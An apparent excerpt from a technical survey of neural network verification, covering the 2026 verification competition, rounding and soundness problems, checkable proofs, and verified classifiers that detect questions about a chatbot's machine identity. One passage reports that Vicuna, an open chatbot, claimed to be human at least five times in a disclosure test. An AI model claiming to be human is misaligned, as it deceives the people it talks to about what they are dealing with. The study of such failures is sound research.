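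A complete verifier must therefore be very slow on some networks, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. (Some questions about transformers are undecidable, so no complete verifier for them can exist.) But the hardness result doesn't identify the slow networks or show that trained networks are among them. It also doesn't rule out verifiers that are sound and fast but sometimes return "unknown", such as a single pass of bound propagation.

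The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables in this way. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 networks. The same tools failed on many ordinary image classifiers, so worst-case hardness is a poor guide to which problems are hard in practice.

### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues presented the results of the seventh competition in Lisbon in July 2026. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks and the extended track had six. The 2025 edition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. A benchmark is a set of related questions, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. It goes into the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it.

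The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. They scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. They give no bonus for speed. A tool with negative points on a benchmark gets zero for it, which limits the penalty for wrong answers.

α,β-CROWN won again, in both tracks. It scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 in the regular track, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Its developers proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, which could have given it an advantage. This probably didn't matter much, since the only three benchmarks on which it missed the top score are among those seven.

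Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the coding agent Claude Code write Vibecheck, a new verifier, over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It came within 3 percent of a verifier that a large group has been developing for years.

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the questions come from safeNLP, a benchmark of two very small sentence classifiers, which it solved completely. Without safeNLP, its share falls from 94 to 91 percent. Its results on six of the benchmarks show how little the size of a network says about its difficulty:

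| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
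| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The winner easily handled the largest network. Its specifications allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, presumably by amounts small enough to leave most neurons stable, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes. Almost all verifiers struggled with the smallest network, which is in the quadrotor benchmark. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved that benchmark, while PyRAT found eight of the 12 counterexamples but proved none of the properties.

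The row on vision transformers is the most discouraging for language systems, because language models are transformers too. The benchmark's two vision transformers have only two or three layers, and its designers kept them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them. Even so, with 100 seconds per question, the winning verifier did not resolve more than a third of the questions.

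Of the 208 questions that α,β-CROWN left unanswered, 200 are about image classifiers. Nine of these concern traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. No tool proved any property of those networks, though α,β-CROWN, the winner, found 36 counterexamples.

The percentages depend heavily on which questions each benchmark includes. The vision transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude images that basic bound propagation could already handle, so their results understate how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary image. Other benchmarks have become too easy to show differences between the tools. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting, settled 149 of the 150 questions about malware classifiers and 1,551 questions in total.

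For a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with certified training and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The results give a better idea of what more computing time could achieve. About 5 percent of the 60,000 runs timed out. On CIFAR-10, the share was 1.3 percent at radius 8, but at radius 2 it was 6.6 percent for a standard network and 14.3 percent for a wider one. The wider network was more accurate on unchanged images (85.4 against 83.5 percent), but α,β-CROWN proved it robust on fewer images (60.3 against 66.0 percent). Because so many runs timed out, it is unclear which of the two is more robust.

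### How far to trust "proved"

The organisers penalised 1,135 answers in the regular track in 2026. Most were harmless. Agate, an early version of a new tool, gave 955 of them, and its developer blames many of these on a last-minute bug that wrote out invalid counterexamples, which are easy to detect. NeuralSAT had 94 penalised answers, nnenum had 58, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck, PyRAT and three other tools had none. The published totals don't separate false proofs from invalid or missing counterexamples, but both lower a tool's score. Without its 86 penalties on safeNLP, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth.

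A tool's clean record is limited evidence that its proofs are correct, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it, and the organisers penalise the other tool if the counterexample is valid. A false proof therefore earns full points if no tool finds a counterexample.

SobolBox evaluates the network at many sample points, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and reports the property as proved if none of the outputs it finds violates it. Its developer says these answers are unsound. In 2026 it still got credit for 115 "proofs" on ACAS Xu, with no penalties on that benchmark.

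The results on the vision transformer benchmark are more worrying. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it proved only 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 classifiers, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and it had ten penalised answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's developers had also removed nearly every question with a counterexample that an attack could find, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. Up to 77 of ACT's proofs are for properties that α,β-CROWN did not prove, and the competition has no way to check them.

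Benchmarks with known answers help expose bugs in verifiers. SAT ReLU is one, since its author knows which formulas can be satisfied. Another is SoundnessBench, which has counterexamples planted where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. In 2025 all of its specifications were false, so any reported proof indicated a bug. The 2026 version has 60 specifications, and five tools each proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 others and Vibecheck to 39, but PyRAT found only seven and CORA none. PyRAT and CORA made no false claims about the rest, as soundness requires, but their results show why a failed search for counterexamples should not be treated as evidence that none exist.

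### Rounding, and the network that actually runs

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but real computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Different processors and software libraries add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

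This became a practical problem in the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results, one under a strict rule and one under a looser rule that accepted a counterexample if it missed by no more than a millionth. More counterexamples were accepted under the looser rule, so more reported proofs were scored as wrong. Penalised answers rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from none to 19 for NNV.

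A tolerance can also make a true property false by loosening its limits, so the 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the specified set. If a counterexample's output then misses by up to 0.0001, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but the organisers don't use it against a tool that reported a proof. They run all these checks with one fixed version of one software library. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the decisions reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right in borderline cases.

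The verifier's own calculations are also subject to rounding errors. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded a millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this does not guarantee soundness. A stricter method is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they make no such claim for graphics processors, which give today's verifiers most of their speed.

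Errors can also occur before the verifier starts. The competition's first file format for specifications had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. The version released in 2026 has a formal grammar and a shared parser.

The network in the file may also differ from the one in use. One benchmark covers networks that help a database find records. The original system is a tree of small networks in which the first chooses which one runs next. Verifiers could not easily handle that choice, so the benchmark uses a single larger network trained to replace the tree. Another benchmark replaces most of an object detector with a much smaller network. Such changes are reasonable in a benchmark, but the resulting proofs do not apply to the original systems.

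*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) proposes verifying the program that runs the network, including its rounding, which would close the gap between the mathematical network and its code. Its benchmark for general software verifiers has 912 problems written in plain C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, though many networks in the main competition are far larger.

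### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can guard against its own bugs by writing out its reasoning for a separate program to check. For the property that $y$ stays below 0.6, such a proof fits in a few lines. It splits on the first ReLU and gives a reason why each case is impossible:

- If $f_1 = 0$, then $f_2 \ge 0$ gives $y = f_1 - f_2 \le 0$.
- If $f_1 = x$, add half of $f_2 \ge 0$ to half of $f_2 \ge 2x - 1$. This gives $f_2 \ge x - 0.5$, so $y \le 0.5$.

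Both results contradict $y \ge 0.6$. The proof consists of the choice of split and the multipliers, which are 1 in the first case and two halves in the second. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker only has to multiply, add, compare and confirm that the cases cover everything, so it can be a short program that uses exact fractions. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers, or whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

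The multipliers don't have to be exact either. If rounding turned the second one into 0.4999, the checker would get $y \le x - 0.4999(2x - 1)$, which is at most 0.5001 for $x$ up to 1, still well below 0.6. Rounding errors in the search can therefore make a proof fail the check if the margin is very small, but they cannot make a correct checker accept a false proof.

The main drawback is size, because a proof needs multipliers for every case that the verifier closed. Reluplex made an average of about 37,000 splits per network to prove the ACAS Xu property about distant, slow aircraft, and verifiers that run on graphics processors can go through millions of cases. Better algorithms can shorten many proofs, but probably not all. A counterexample is always short evidence that a specification is false, but if every true specification also had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most computer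 scientists doubt.

A checked proof would settle doubtful cases such as ACT's 200 transformer results. It would not reveal a badly chosen specification or a difference between the verified network file and the deployed network, and a proof in exact arithmetic does not cover rounding in the deployed network. The competition does not yet require such proofs for properties that a tool reports as true, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal as research on generating them grows.

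## Verifying a classifier of sentences

Verifiers still fail on many questions about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and text encoders have millions. Casadio and colleagues therefore leave the encoder unverified and prove properties of a much smaller network that classifies its output. This classifier takes 30 numbers as input, has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, and returns two scores, one for questions that ask whether the chatbot is a machine and one for everything else. It has 4,226 parameters, compared with 22 million in the encoder they use most, a version of Sentence-BERT.

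Researchers first reword each training question in several ways. An encoder maps each rewording to a point, called its embedding, and a program draws a box around each question's points. The researchers then train the classifier to give the right answer throughout each box and run a verifier to prove that it does. The proof's usefulness depends mostly on which sentences have embeddings in the box.

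### Robot questions, medical questions and disclosure laws

The robot questions come from R-U-A-Robot, a dataset whose creators wanted to prevent human-sounding machines from deceiving people over the telephone. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi et al., 2023), the paper that introduced the software for this method, describes 6,800 sentences with three labels: asks about identity, asks something else, and ambiguous. The later experiments use two classes of equal size.

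The other dataset has 2,917 sentences, of which 1,417 are medical queries. The chatbot should recognise every medical query so that it can decline to give advice. These queries cover many subjects, from headaches to the aftercare of an abscess, and some have no verb, whereas the robot questions are all different wordings of nearly the same question.

Disclosure laws were mostly proposals when this work began, but several are now in force. Since 2019, California has barred anyone from using a bot to mislead people online about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers must say so if a consumer clearly asks. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design their systems to tell people when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious.

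The designers' description of a benchmark based on this work, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, presents the EU rule as a duty to disclose when a user asks. The Act requires disclosure whether or not the user asks, so a notice at the start of the chat may satisfy it without any classifier. Recognising the question matters more for complying with a rule like Utah's, and for ensuring that a chatbot doesn't later contradict its own notice.

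### Drawing a box around a question

The rewordings come from simple rules and from language models. Character rules imitate typing errors, as in "Are you a robt?". Word rules delete, repeat or reorder words, change a verb's tense or number, or add a negation. To reword whole sentences, Casadio and colleagues used Polyjuice, a small model built to generate variants of a sentence, and later Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023.

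Let $s_0$ be the original sentence and $s_1, \dots, s_b$ its rewordings. The semantic subspace of $s_0$ is the smallest box that contains all their embeddings:

$$S = \{x : \min_i E(s_i)_j \le x_j \le \max_i E(s_i)_j \text{ for every coordinate } j\}$$

With one rewording from each of the six word rules, each box encloses seven points.

The tightest shape around the points is their convex hull, which contains only weighted averages of them. Casadio and colleagues would prefer it to a box but rule it out because computing it takes time that grows like $p^{m/2}$ for $p$ points in $m$ dimensions. For seven points in 30 dimensions, that is about 5 trillion steps. The hull would probably be a poor choice anyway, because a box can contain new sentences only by being looser than the hull. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so their hull has no volume in a 30-dimensional space and would almost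 never contain the embedding of a new sentence.

A box that is too loose makes proofs harder, though, and a box is especially loose when its points lie along a diagonal. For example, the smallest upright box around the points (0, 0), (5, 5), (2, 3) and (3, 2) has an area of 25. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees reduces this to 10.

Singular value decomposition finds such a rotation. It factors the matrix $X$, which has one row for each embedded sentence, as $X = U \Sigma V^{T}$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the data extend along them, and $XV$ gives the coordinates of every sentence along these directions. In the example, the directions are the two diagonals. Casadio and colleagues rotate the data, so the verifier can still use upright boxes.

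### The embedding gap and three ways to measure it

The embedding gap is the mismatch between a region of embedding space and the set of sentences it is meant to represent. It arises because most points in the space don't correspond to any sentence. The problem is smaller for images, because any small change to a photograph's pixels gives another image.

A verifier can prove a property of a box that contains no sentences except those used to draw it. It can also find a counterexample at a point that corresponds to no sentence, so the classifier may still be right about every sentence in a box that fails verification.

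A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Vicuna reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences are in a proved box, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies the second.

Casadio and colleagues argue that researchers should report three measures together. Suppose there are $l$ boxes $S_1, \dots, S_l$, and the classifier should assign class $c_i$ to every point in $S_i$. Verifiability is the share of boxes for which the verifier finds a proof:

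$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathrm{proved}(N, S_i, c_i)$$

where "proved" is 1 if the verifier succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. Generalisability is the share of new, similar sentences that fall inside at least one box. If $T$ is the set of their embeddings, it is

$$\frac{|T \cap (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_l)|}{|T|}$$

Embedding error is the share of boxes that contain a sentence from another class. If $T^-$ is a set of embeddings of such sentences, it is

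$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathbb{1}[T^- \cap S_i \ne \emptyset]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Of the three measures, only verifiability necessarily depends on the classifier. Generalisability and embedding error depend on the encoder, the boxes and the sentences chosen for the test, and both are measured on samples even when the boxes have been verified.

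### Small boxes are easy to prove but nearly empty

Casadio and colleagues compared several kinds of region on the robot data, using a classifier with no special training. To measure generalisability, they applied eleven character and word rules to the 3,400 robot questions, four times each, which gave 144,500 rewordings. They used two verifiers: ERAN, which relies on abstract interpretation, and Marabou, which searches an exact encoding of the network.

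| Regions | Average volume | Rewordings inside any region | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, half-width 0.005 | $10^{-60}$ | 1.95% | 88.67% | – |
| Cubes, half-width 0.05 | $10^{-30}$ | 38.47% | 0.00% | 1.79% |
| Boxes around word-level rewordings | $1.3 \times 10^{-30}$ | 47.67% | 1.80% | 11.69% |
| One box around all robot questions | $7.6 \times 10^{-11}$ | 50.91% | 0.00% | – |

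(To make the single large box, a program started from the smallest box around all the robot questions and moved its faces inwards until no sentence from the other class was left inside.)

Choosing regions by verifiability alone would select the least useful ones. The smallest cubes have by far the highest verifiability, but all 3,400 together contain only 2,821 of the rewordings, an average of fewer than one each. On the medical data, ERAN proved 97.86 percent of such cubes, and the cubes contained 10 of 11,209 rewordings.

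On both measures, the word-level boxes do better than cubes of nearly the same volume, so their shape must account for most of the difference. This comparison is the best evidence for drawing regions around rewordings. The boxes contain nearly half of the rewordings even though they fill less than $10^{-22}$ percent of the smallest box around the whole dataset.

The figures of 47.67 and 11.69 percent cannot be combined, however, because the first covers rewordings in all 3,400 boxes, and Marabou proved the property for only about 400 of them. The share of rewordings in those 400 could be much lower than 47.67 percent.

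The rewordings are also only partly new, because more than half of the rules used for the test are the six word rules that produced the boxes. A rule that changes the tense of a verb can apply in only one or two places in a short question, so some test sentences are probably identical to sentences used to draw the boxes.

### Training inside the boxes

Casadio and colleagues improved verifiability mainly by changing the training. Their method is a form of adversarial training in which the search for a damaging point stays inside the semantic subspace $S$. It starts from a training example and repeats the step

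$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}_S\big[x_t + \gamma \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big]$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss, $y$ is the correct class, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The step moves every coordinate in the direction that increases the loss, and $\mathrm{proj}_S$ moves any coordinate that has left the box back to the nearest face. Standard adversarial training uses one step size for all coordinates, but these boxes can be much wider in some directions than in others, so $\gamma$ contains a separate step size for each coordinate.

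The next table gives the share of boxes that Marabou verified after different kinds of training. The robot boxes enclose word-level rewordings, and the medical boxes enclose rewordings by Polyjuice.

| Training | Robot boxes proved | Medical boxes proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.69% | 61.57% |
| Ordinary, with the rewordings added to the data | 11.30% | 38.22% |
| Adversarial, inside cubes of half-width 0.05 | 41.93% | 66.22% |
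| Adversarial, inside the boxes themselves | 45.12% | 82.24% |

Adding the rewordings as extra examples did not help, presumably because it trains the classifier only at separate points and leaves out the space between them. Adversarial training inside the boxes helped a great deal and lowered test accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the rewordings was the key to this success. The medical results in the table support this conclusion, but the robot results support it only weakly, because training inside plain cubes produced 30 of the 33 points of improvement. When ERAN checked the same medical boxes, the classifier trained on cubes did slightly better than the one trained on the boxes (59.76 against 57.36 percent). It seems safer to conclude that adversarial training in regions of about the right size helps, and that regions drawn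 around rewordings sometimes help more.

The choice of verifier made a comparable difference. For the best medical classifier, ERAN proved the property for 57.36 percent of the boxes, Marabou for 82.24 percent and α,β-CROWN for 88.41 percent. If α,β-CROWN's proofs are correct, then for at least 6 percent of all the boxes, the property was true but Marabou failed to prove it. The shape of the regions also mattered with CORA, which proved the property for 55.73 percent of them when they were zonotopes but only 29.10 percent when they were boxes. The strongest verifiers did not support zonotopes as input regions, so it is unknown how much zonotopes would improve their results.

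### Rewordings that change the question

A semantic subspace is reliable only if the rewordings that define it keep the original label. Casadio and colleagues had two people judge 290 pairs of original and reworded sentences. When simple rules reworded the robot questions, the judges accepted the original label in 88 and 85 percent of cases. When Vicuna reworded them, the judges accepted it in only 78 and 70 percent, and considered it wrong in 20 and 24 percent. By this estimate, more than a fifth of Vicuna's rewordings no longer ask whether the chatbot is a machine, but the boxes still include them under the original label.

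The judges also disagreed about which labels were wrong, with an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This may be partly because the coefficient tends to be low when nearly all the ratings are the same, but some of the questions are also hard to classify. Both judges thought that "if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person" was close in meaning to its original, which asked whether having feelings would make the chatbot a computer or a human, but that it no longer had the same label. If two careful readers cannot agree on which sentences require disclosure, a verifier has no correct specification to check the classifier against.

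Vicuna made other kinds of mistakes with the medical queries. It turned "Where did my period go??" into a sentence about having misplaced a period, and "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!".

Casadio and colleagues removed bad rewordings automatically. They computed the cosine similarity, $v \cdot w / (\|v\|\|w\|)$, between each rewording's embedding $v$ and the original's embedding $w$, and kept the rewording only if the similarity was above 0.6. With the Sentence-BERT encoder, this removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions but less than 1 percent of the word-level rewordings, even though the word-level rewordings include negations.

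This filter relies on the encoder it is supposed to check, so it keeps any unrelated sentence that the encoder wrongly places close to the original. Removing distant points also makes the boxes smaller, and smaller boxes are easier to verify whether or not the removed sentences were bad. The higher verifiability that followed is therefore weak evidence that the filter removes the right sentences.

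### The best results

In their final experiments, Casadio and colleagues drew each box around character-level, word-level and Vicuna rewordings together. The figures in this table count only sentences in boxes that Marabou verified, unlike the earlier figures for generalisability.

| Training and rewordings | Robot boxes proved | Robot rewordings in proved boxes | Medical boxes proved | Medical rewordings in proved boxes |
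|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.56% | 2.85% | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| Adversarial, all rewordings | 15.92% | 19.00% | 70.61% | 70.05% |
| Adversarial, filtered rewordings | 21.89% | 21.65% | 73.47% | 70.6% |

The best setting reaches 21.89 percent verifiability and 21.65 percent generalisability on the robot questions, and 73.47 and 70.6 percent on the medical ones. Verifiability and generalisability are close in every row. Casadio and colleagues take this as a sign that better boxes reduce the trade-off between the two.

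A simpler explanation is that the test sentences may be the same ones used to draw the boxes. The generalisability tests used 44,013 robot rewordings and 15,530 medical ones, exactly the numbers generated for drawing the boxes. If these are the same sentences, each box contains its own rewordings by construction, except those the filter removed. Proving 22 percent of the boxes would then automatically cover about 22 percent of the rewordings, and the generalisability figures would provide almost no evidence about new sentences. A better test would use questions that people wrote independently of the training data, but every test of generalisability here uses computer-made rewordings of the training questions.

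The results for embedding error don't have this problem, because they use rewordings of sentences from the other class. The highest rate was 0.09 percent, or 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes, and no medical box contained a wrong sentence. The count seems to include only proved boxes, since it differs between classifiers tested with the same encoder. Roughly 744 boxes were proved in that setting, so 3 would be about 0.4 percent of them, which is still low. The wrong sentences include "You a liar" and "You a chump". A chatbot would do little harm by answering these with a disclosure that it is a machine. The low rate suggests that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't measure how many real questions the boxes miss.

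Larger encoders made verification harder. With encoders of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, Marabou verified 11 to 12 percent of the robot boxes and 20 to 25 percent of the medical ones, even after adversarial training. The boxes were more than 50 orders of magnitude larger in volume than with Sentence-BERT. Keeping the classifier small as the encoder grows doesn't guarantee that it stays easy to verify.

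### safeNLP

The same team turned this method into safeNLP, which in 2024 became the first language benchmark in the annual verification competition. The 2025 version, described by Kaulen and colleagues, has two classifiers, one for each dataset, both trained adversarially inside the boxes, and 1,080 randomly chosen specifications. For each specification, a tool has 20 seconds to determine whether the classifier assigns the positive class to every point in one box. All seven ranked tools were run on it.

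A verifier can settle such a question with either a proof or a counterexample. If it settles every box, each box without a proof contains a real counterexample, so a better verifier could not prove any more of them. Progress then requires better classifiers, encoders or boxes.

### Using the classifier as a filter

Casadio and colleagues propose placing the verified classifier in front of a large language model. If the classifier flags a message, a simple rule-based program answers, for example with a fixed disclosure. All other messages go to the language model. This design avoids having to verify the language model. Casadio and colleagues accept some false alarms because an unnecessary disclosure is less serious than a missing one.

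To show the need for a filter, the researchers instructed Vicuna to answer questions about its identity with one fixed sentence. Its F1 score, which combines the share of identity questions it caught with the share of its detections that were correct, was about 55 percent, while the trained classifiers scored between 75 and 95 percent. Vicuna also claimed to be human at least five times. But it is a small model from 2023, and the test left out about 40 percent of its answers because of technical errors. Current language models would probably do much better, so the argument for such a filter now depends more on the guarantee than on accuracy.

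In the best setting, about 78 percent of the reworded robot questions fall outside every proved box, and for these designers can rely only on the classifier's test results. The same classifier recognised 94 percent of the questions in a reworded test set, compared with 72 percent for the classifier without adversarial training. Most of the questions it recognises must therefore fall outside the proved boxes.

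Adversarial training also increased false alarms. On the original test set, 85 percent of the messages flagged by the adversarially trained classifier asked about identity, down from 96 percent with ordinary training. If the test set is evenly split between the two classes, the classifier wrongly flagged about 17 percent of the other messages, up from about 4 percent. The rate in ordinary conversation could be lower, since the dataset's negative examples include questions that resemble identity questions, such as "Are you a liar".

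Casadio and colleagues suggest using the proved boxes and the classifier together, so that the classifier can catch questions outside the boxes. The combination can catch more questions than the boxes alone, but it flags the same questions as the classifier alone, because the classifier is proved to flag every point in the boxes. The proof does give designers more confidence in some of the filter's decisions.

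Designers could get a larger guarantee without a verifier by writing a program that flags a message if the classifier flags it or if its embedding falls in any of the 3,400 boxes. This takes about 204,000 comparisons per message, which a computer can do almost instantly. The program would therefore flag every message in every box, including the 78 percent of boxes for which Marabou found no proof. It might cause more false alarms, but the low embedding error of the proved boxes suggests that the increase would be small. So for this property, verification is more useful for finding where a classifier is fragile and for comparing training methods than for providing the guarantee.

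Neither approach helps with questions the boxes were not designed to cover. A user might ask in another language, hide the question in a long message about something else, or write "I'm a person, by the way" and then, in the next message, "And you?". The classifier processes one message at a time, so it lacks the context needed to interpret "And you?". If the classifier misses a question, the message goes to the language model, which may well answer truthfully, but no proof covers that answer.

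## Stating a property in human concepts

The boxes in the safeNLP benchmark define "asks for medical advice" only by example. Requirements about images are just as hard to write down. A car should brake when a stop sign is in view, but nobody can list the combinations of pixel values that show a stop sign.

### A second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed letting another network define the concept. Let $f$ be the network under test, which reads a camera image and chooses "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". Someone trains a second network $g$, called a specification network, only to recognise stop signs. In NESAL, the language that Xie and colleagues designed, the requirement becomes:

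$$\{x_1 = x_2\} \quad y_1 \leftarrow f(x_1) \,\wedge\, y_2 \leftarrow g(x_2) \quad \{y_2 = \text{yes} \rightarrow y_1 = \text{decelerate}\}$$

The first bracket sets the same image as input to both networks, the middle part runs them, and the last bracket is the condition their outputs must satisfy.

To check this, the verifier puts both networks into one exact encoding and sets their inputs equal. A counterexample is an image for which $g$ outputs "yes" and $f$ outputs something other than "decelerate", and a proof covers every possible image. The solver handles the two networks as a longer list of constraints, so Xie and colleagues could build their prototype on Marabou without substantial changes to its core, but any unstable neurons in $g$ add to the number of cases.

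The competition's original specification format allowed only one network per query, so users had to merge networks into a single file first. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version, which accepts several networks, though a verifier may still reject such queries.

### Fifty proofs out of 2,200

Xie and colleagues tested three properties on networks for handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The networks were tiny, with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons each, and the sign images were only 16 pixels wide.

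- Whenever $g$ recognises a given class, $f$ returns that class.
- Whenever an input resembles the training data and $f$ assigns it a given class, $f$ does so with high confidence. Here $g$ is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which it does badly for unfamiliar inputs.
- The outputs of $f$ and $g$ differ by at most a small amount.

This gave 2,200 tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each. One timed out. The prototype proved the first property for all the traffic-sign networks, a total of 50 tasks, and found counterexamples in the rest. Xie and colleagues note that they had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, and suggest that the low resolution of the sign images explains the 50 proofs.

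The first property could also be true only because $g$ never outputs "yes", in which case it would hold whatever $f$ outputs. A network with five neurons per layer, trained to detect one kind of sign, could plausibly never do so, and the paper reports no check for this. Finding one image per network on which $g$ outputs "yes" would rule it out.

The autoencoder did make counterexamples more useful. Without it, Marabou's counterexamples for the digit networks were often random noise, and Xie and colleagues could not find one that looked like the original data. The counterexamples they show from the autoencoder version look much more like digits.

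### When the recogniser is wrong

Even if $f$ provably satisfies the specification, it can behave wrongly when $g$ makes an error. If snow covers a stop sign and $g$ fails to detect it, $f$ may accelerate without violating the specification. If $g$ classifies a red balloon as a stop sign, the specification requires the car to brake for the balloon.

Xie and colleagues recommend training $g$ on different data from $f$, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply reference networks. Their experiments do not measure how much either suggestion would help.

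The dependence on $g$ is easy to quantify, however. The proof establishes that $f$ brakes whenever $g$ answers "yes", so any real stop sign on which $f$ fails is one that $g$ missed:

$$P(f \text{ fails} \mid \text{stop sign}) \;\le\; P(g \text{ misses} \mid \text{stop sign})$$

If $g$ misses 2 percent of the signs in a labelled sample, $f$ fails on at most 2 percent of them. But anyone who has the sample can run $f$ on it and count the failures, which gives a figure at least as accurate, so for ordinary driving the proof adds little to a test.

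It adds more in two other situations. An attacker who wants to stop $f$ from braking has to find an image that also fools $g$. An organisation that has tested $g$ once on expensive or confidential data can get the same bound for each new version of $f$ without using the data again.

Even then, developers could often do without the proof, as with the boxes around robot questions. They could run $g$ in the car and have the car brake whenever $g$ outputs "yes". The case for the proof is strongest where such an override is impractical, or where developers mainly want counterexamples for debugging $f$.

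In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues use CLIP, a much larger recogniser trained on images and their captions. They represent a concept such as "wheels" by the average embedding of several captions that mention it, and measure its strength in an image by cosine similarity. A typical specification is that whenever a classifier labels an image "truck", "wheels" is stronger in that image than "ears".

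They acknowledge that their verification is sound only relative to this measure. They answer the objection by testing the measure on labelled images and attempting proofs only for concepts that CLIP represents well. In the experiments, they kept only comparisons that held on more than 95 percent of the training images. They also expect the measure to improve as models like CLIP grow.

CLIP's image encoder is too large to include in the query, so Mangal and colleagues learned a linear map from the classifier's own embeddings to CLIP's. The classifier's last layer is also linear, so a solver finishes the query in seconds. But the recogniser now depends on the network it is supposed to check. CLIP labelled one photograph of a plane correctly, while the classifier labelled it "ship". When the researchers passed the classifier's embedding through the map, CLIP's label also changed to "ship".

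The properties held only in small regions of the embedding space, and some of those regions contained a single point. A follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), uses the same kind of comparison to look for likely errors while the classifier runs. This does not require a proof over a region.

### From an ordinary sentence to a query

Another option is to use the recogniser before verification and let a person check its output. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, built a pipeline that starts from a sentence such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded" and one photograph $x$:

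1. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude").
2. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects described in words, draws a rectangle around the beak.
3. The user approves or rejects the rectangle.
4. A program writes the query "for all $x'$ in $B(x, \text{rectangle})$, $N(x') = N(x)$", where $B$ contains the versions of the photograph with the beak masked.
5. An ordinary verifier tries to prove it.

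The perception model can be any size because it is not part of the query. But each proof covers only variations of one photograph, whereas a proof of the stop-sign specification would cover every image.

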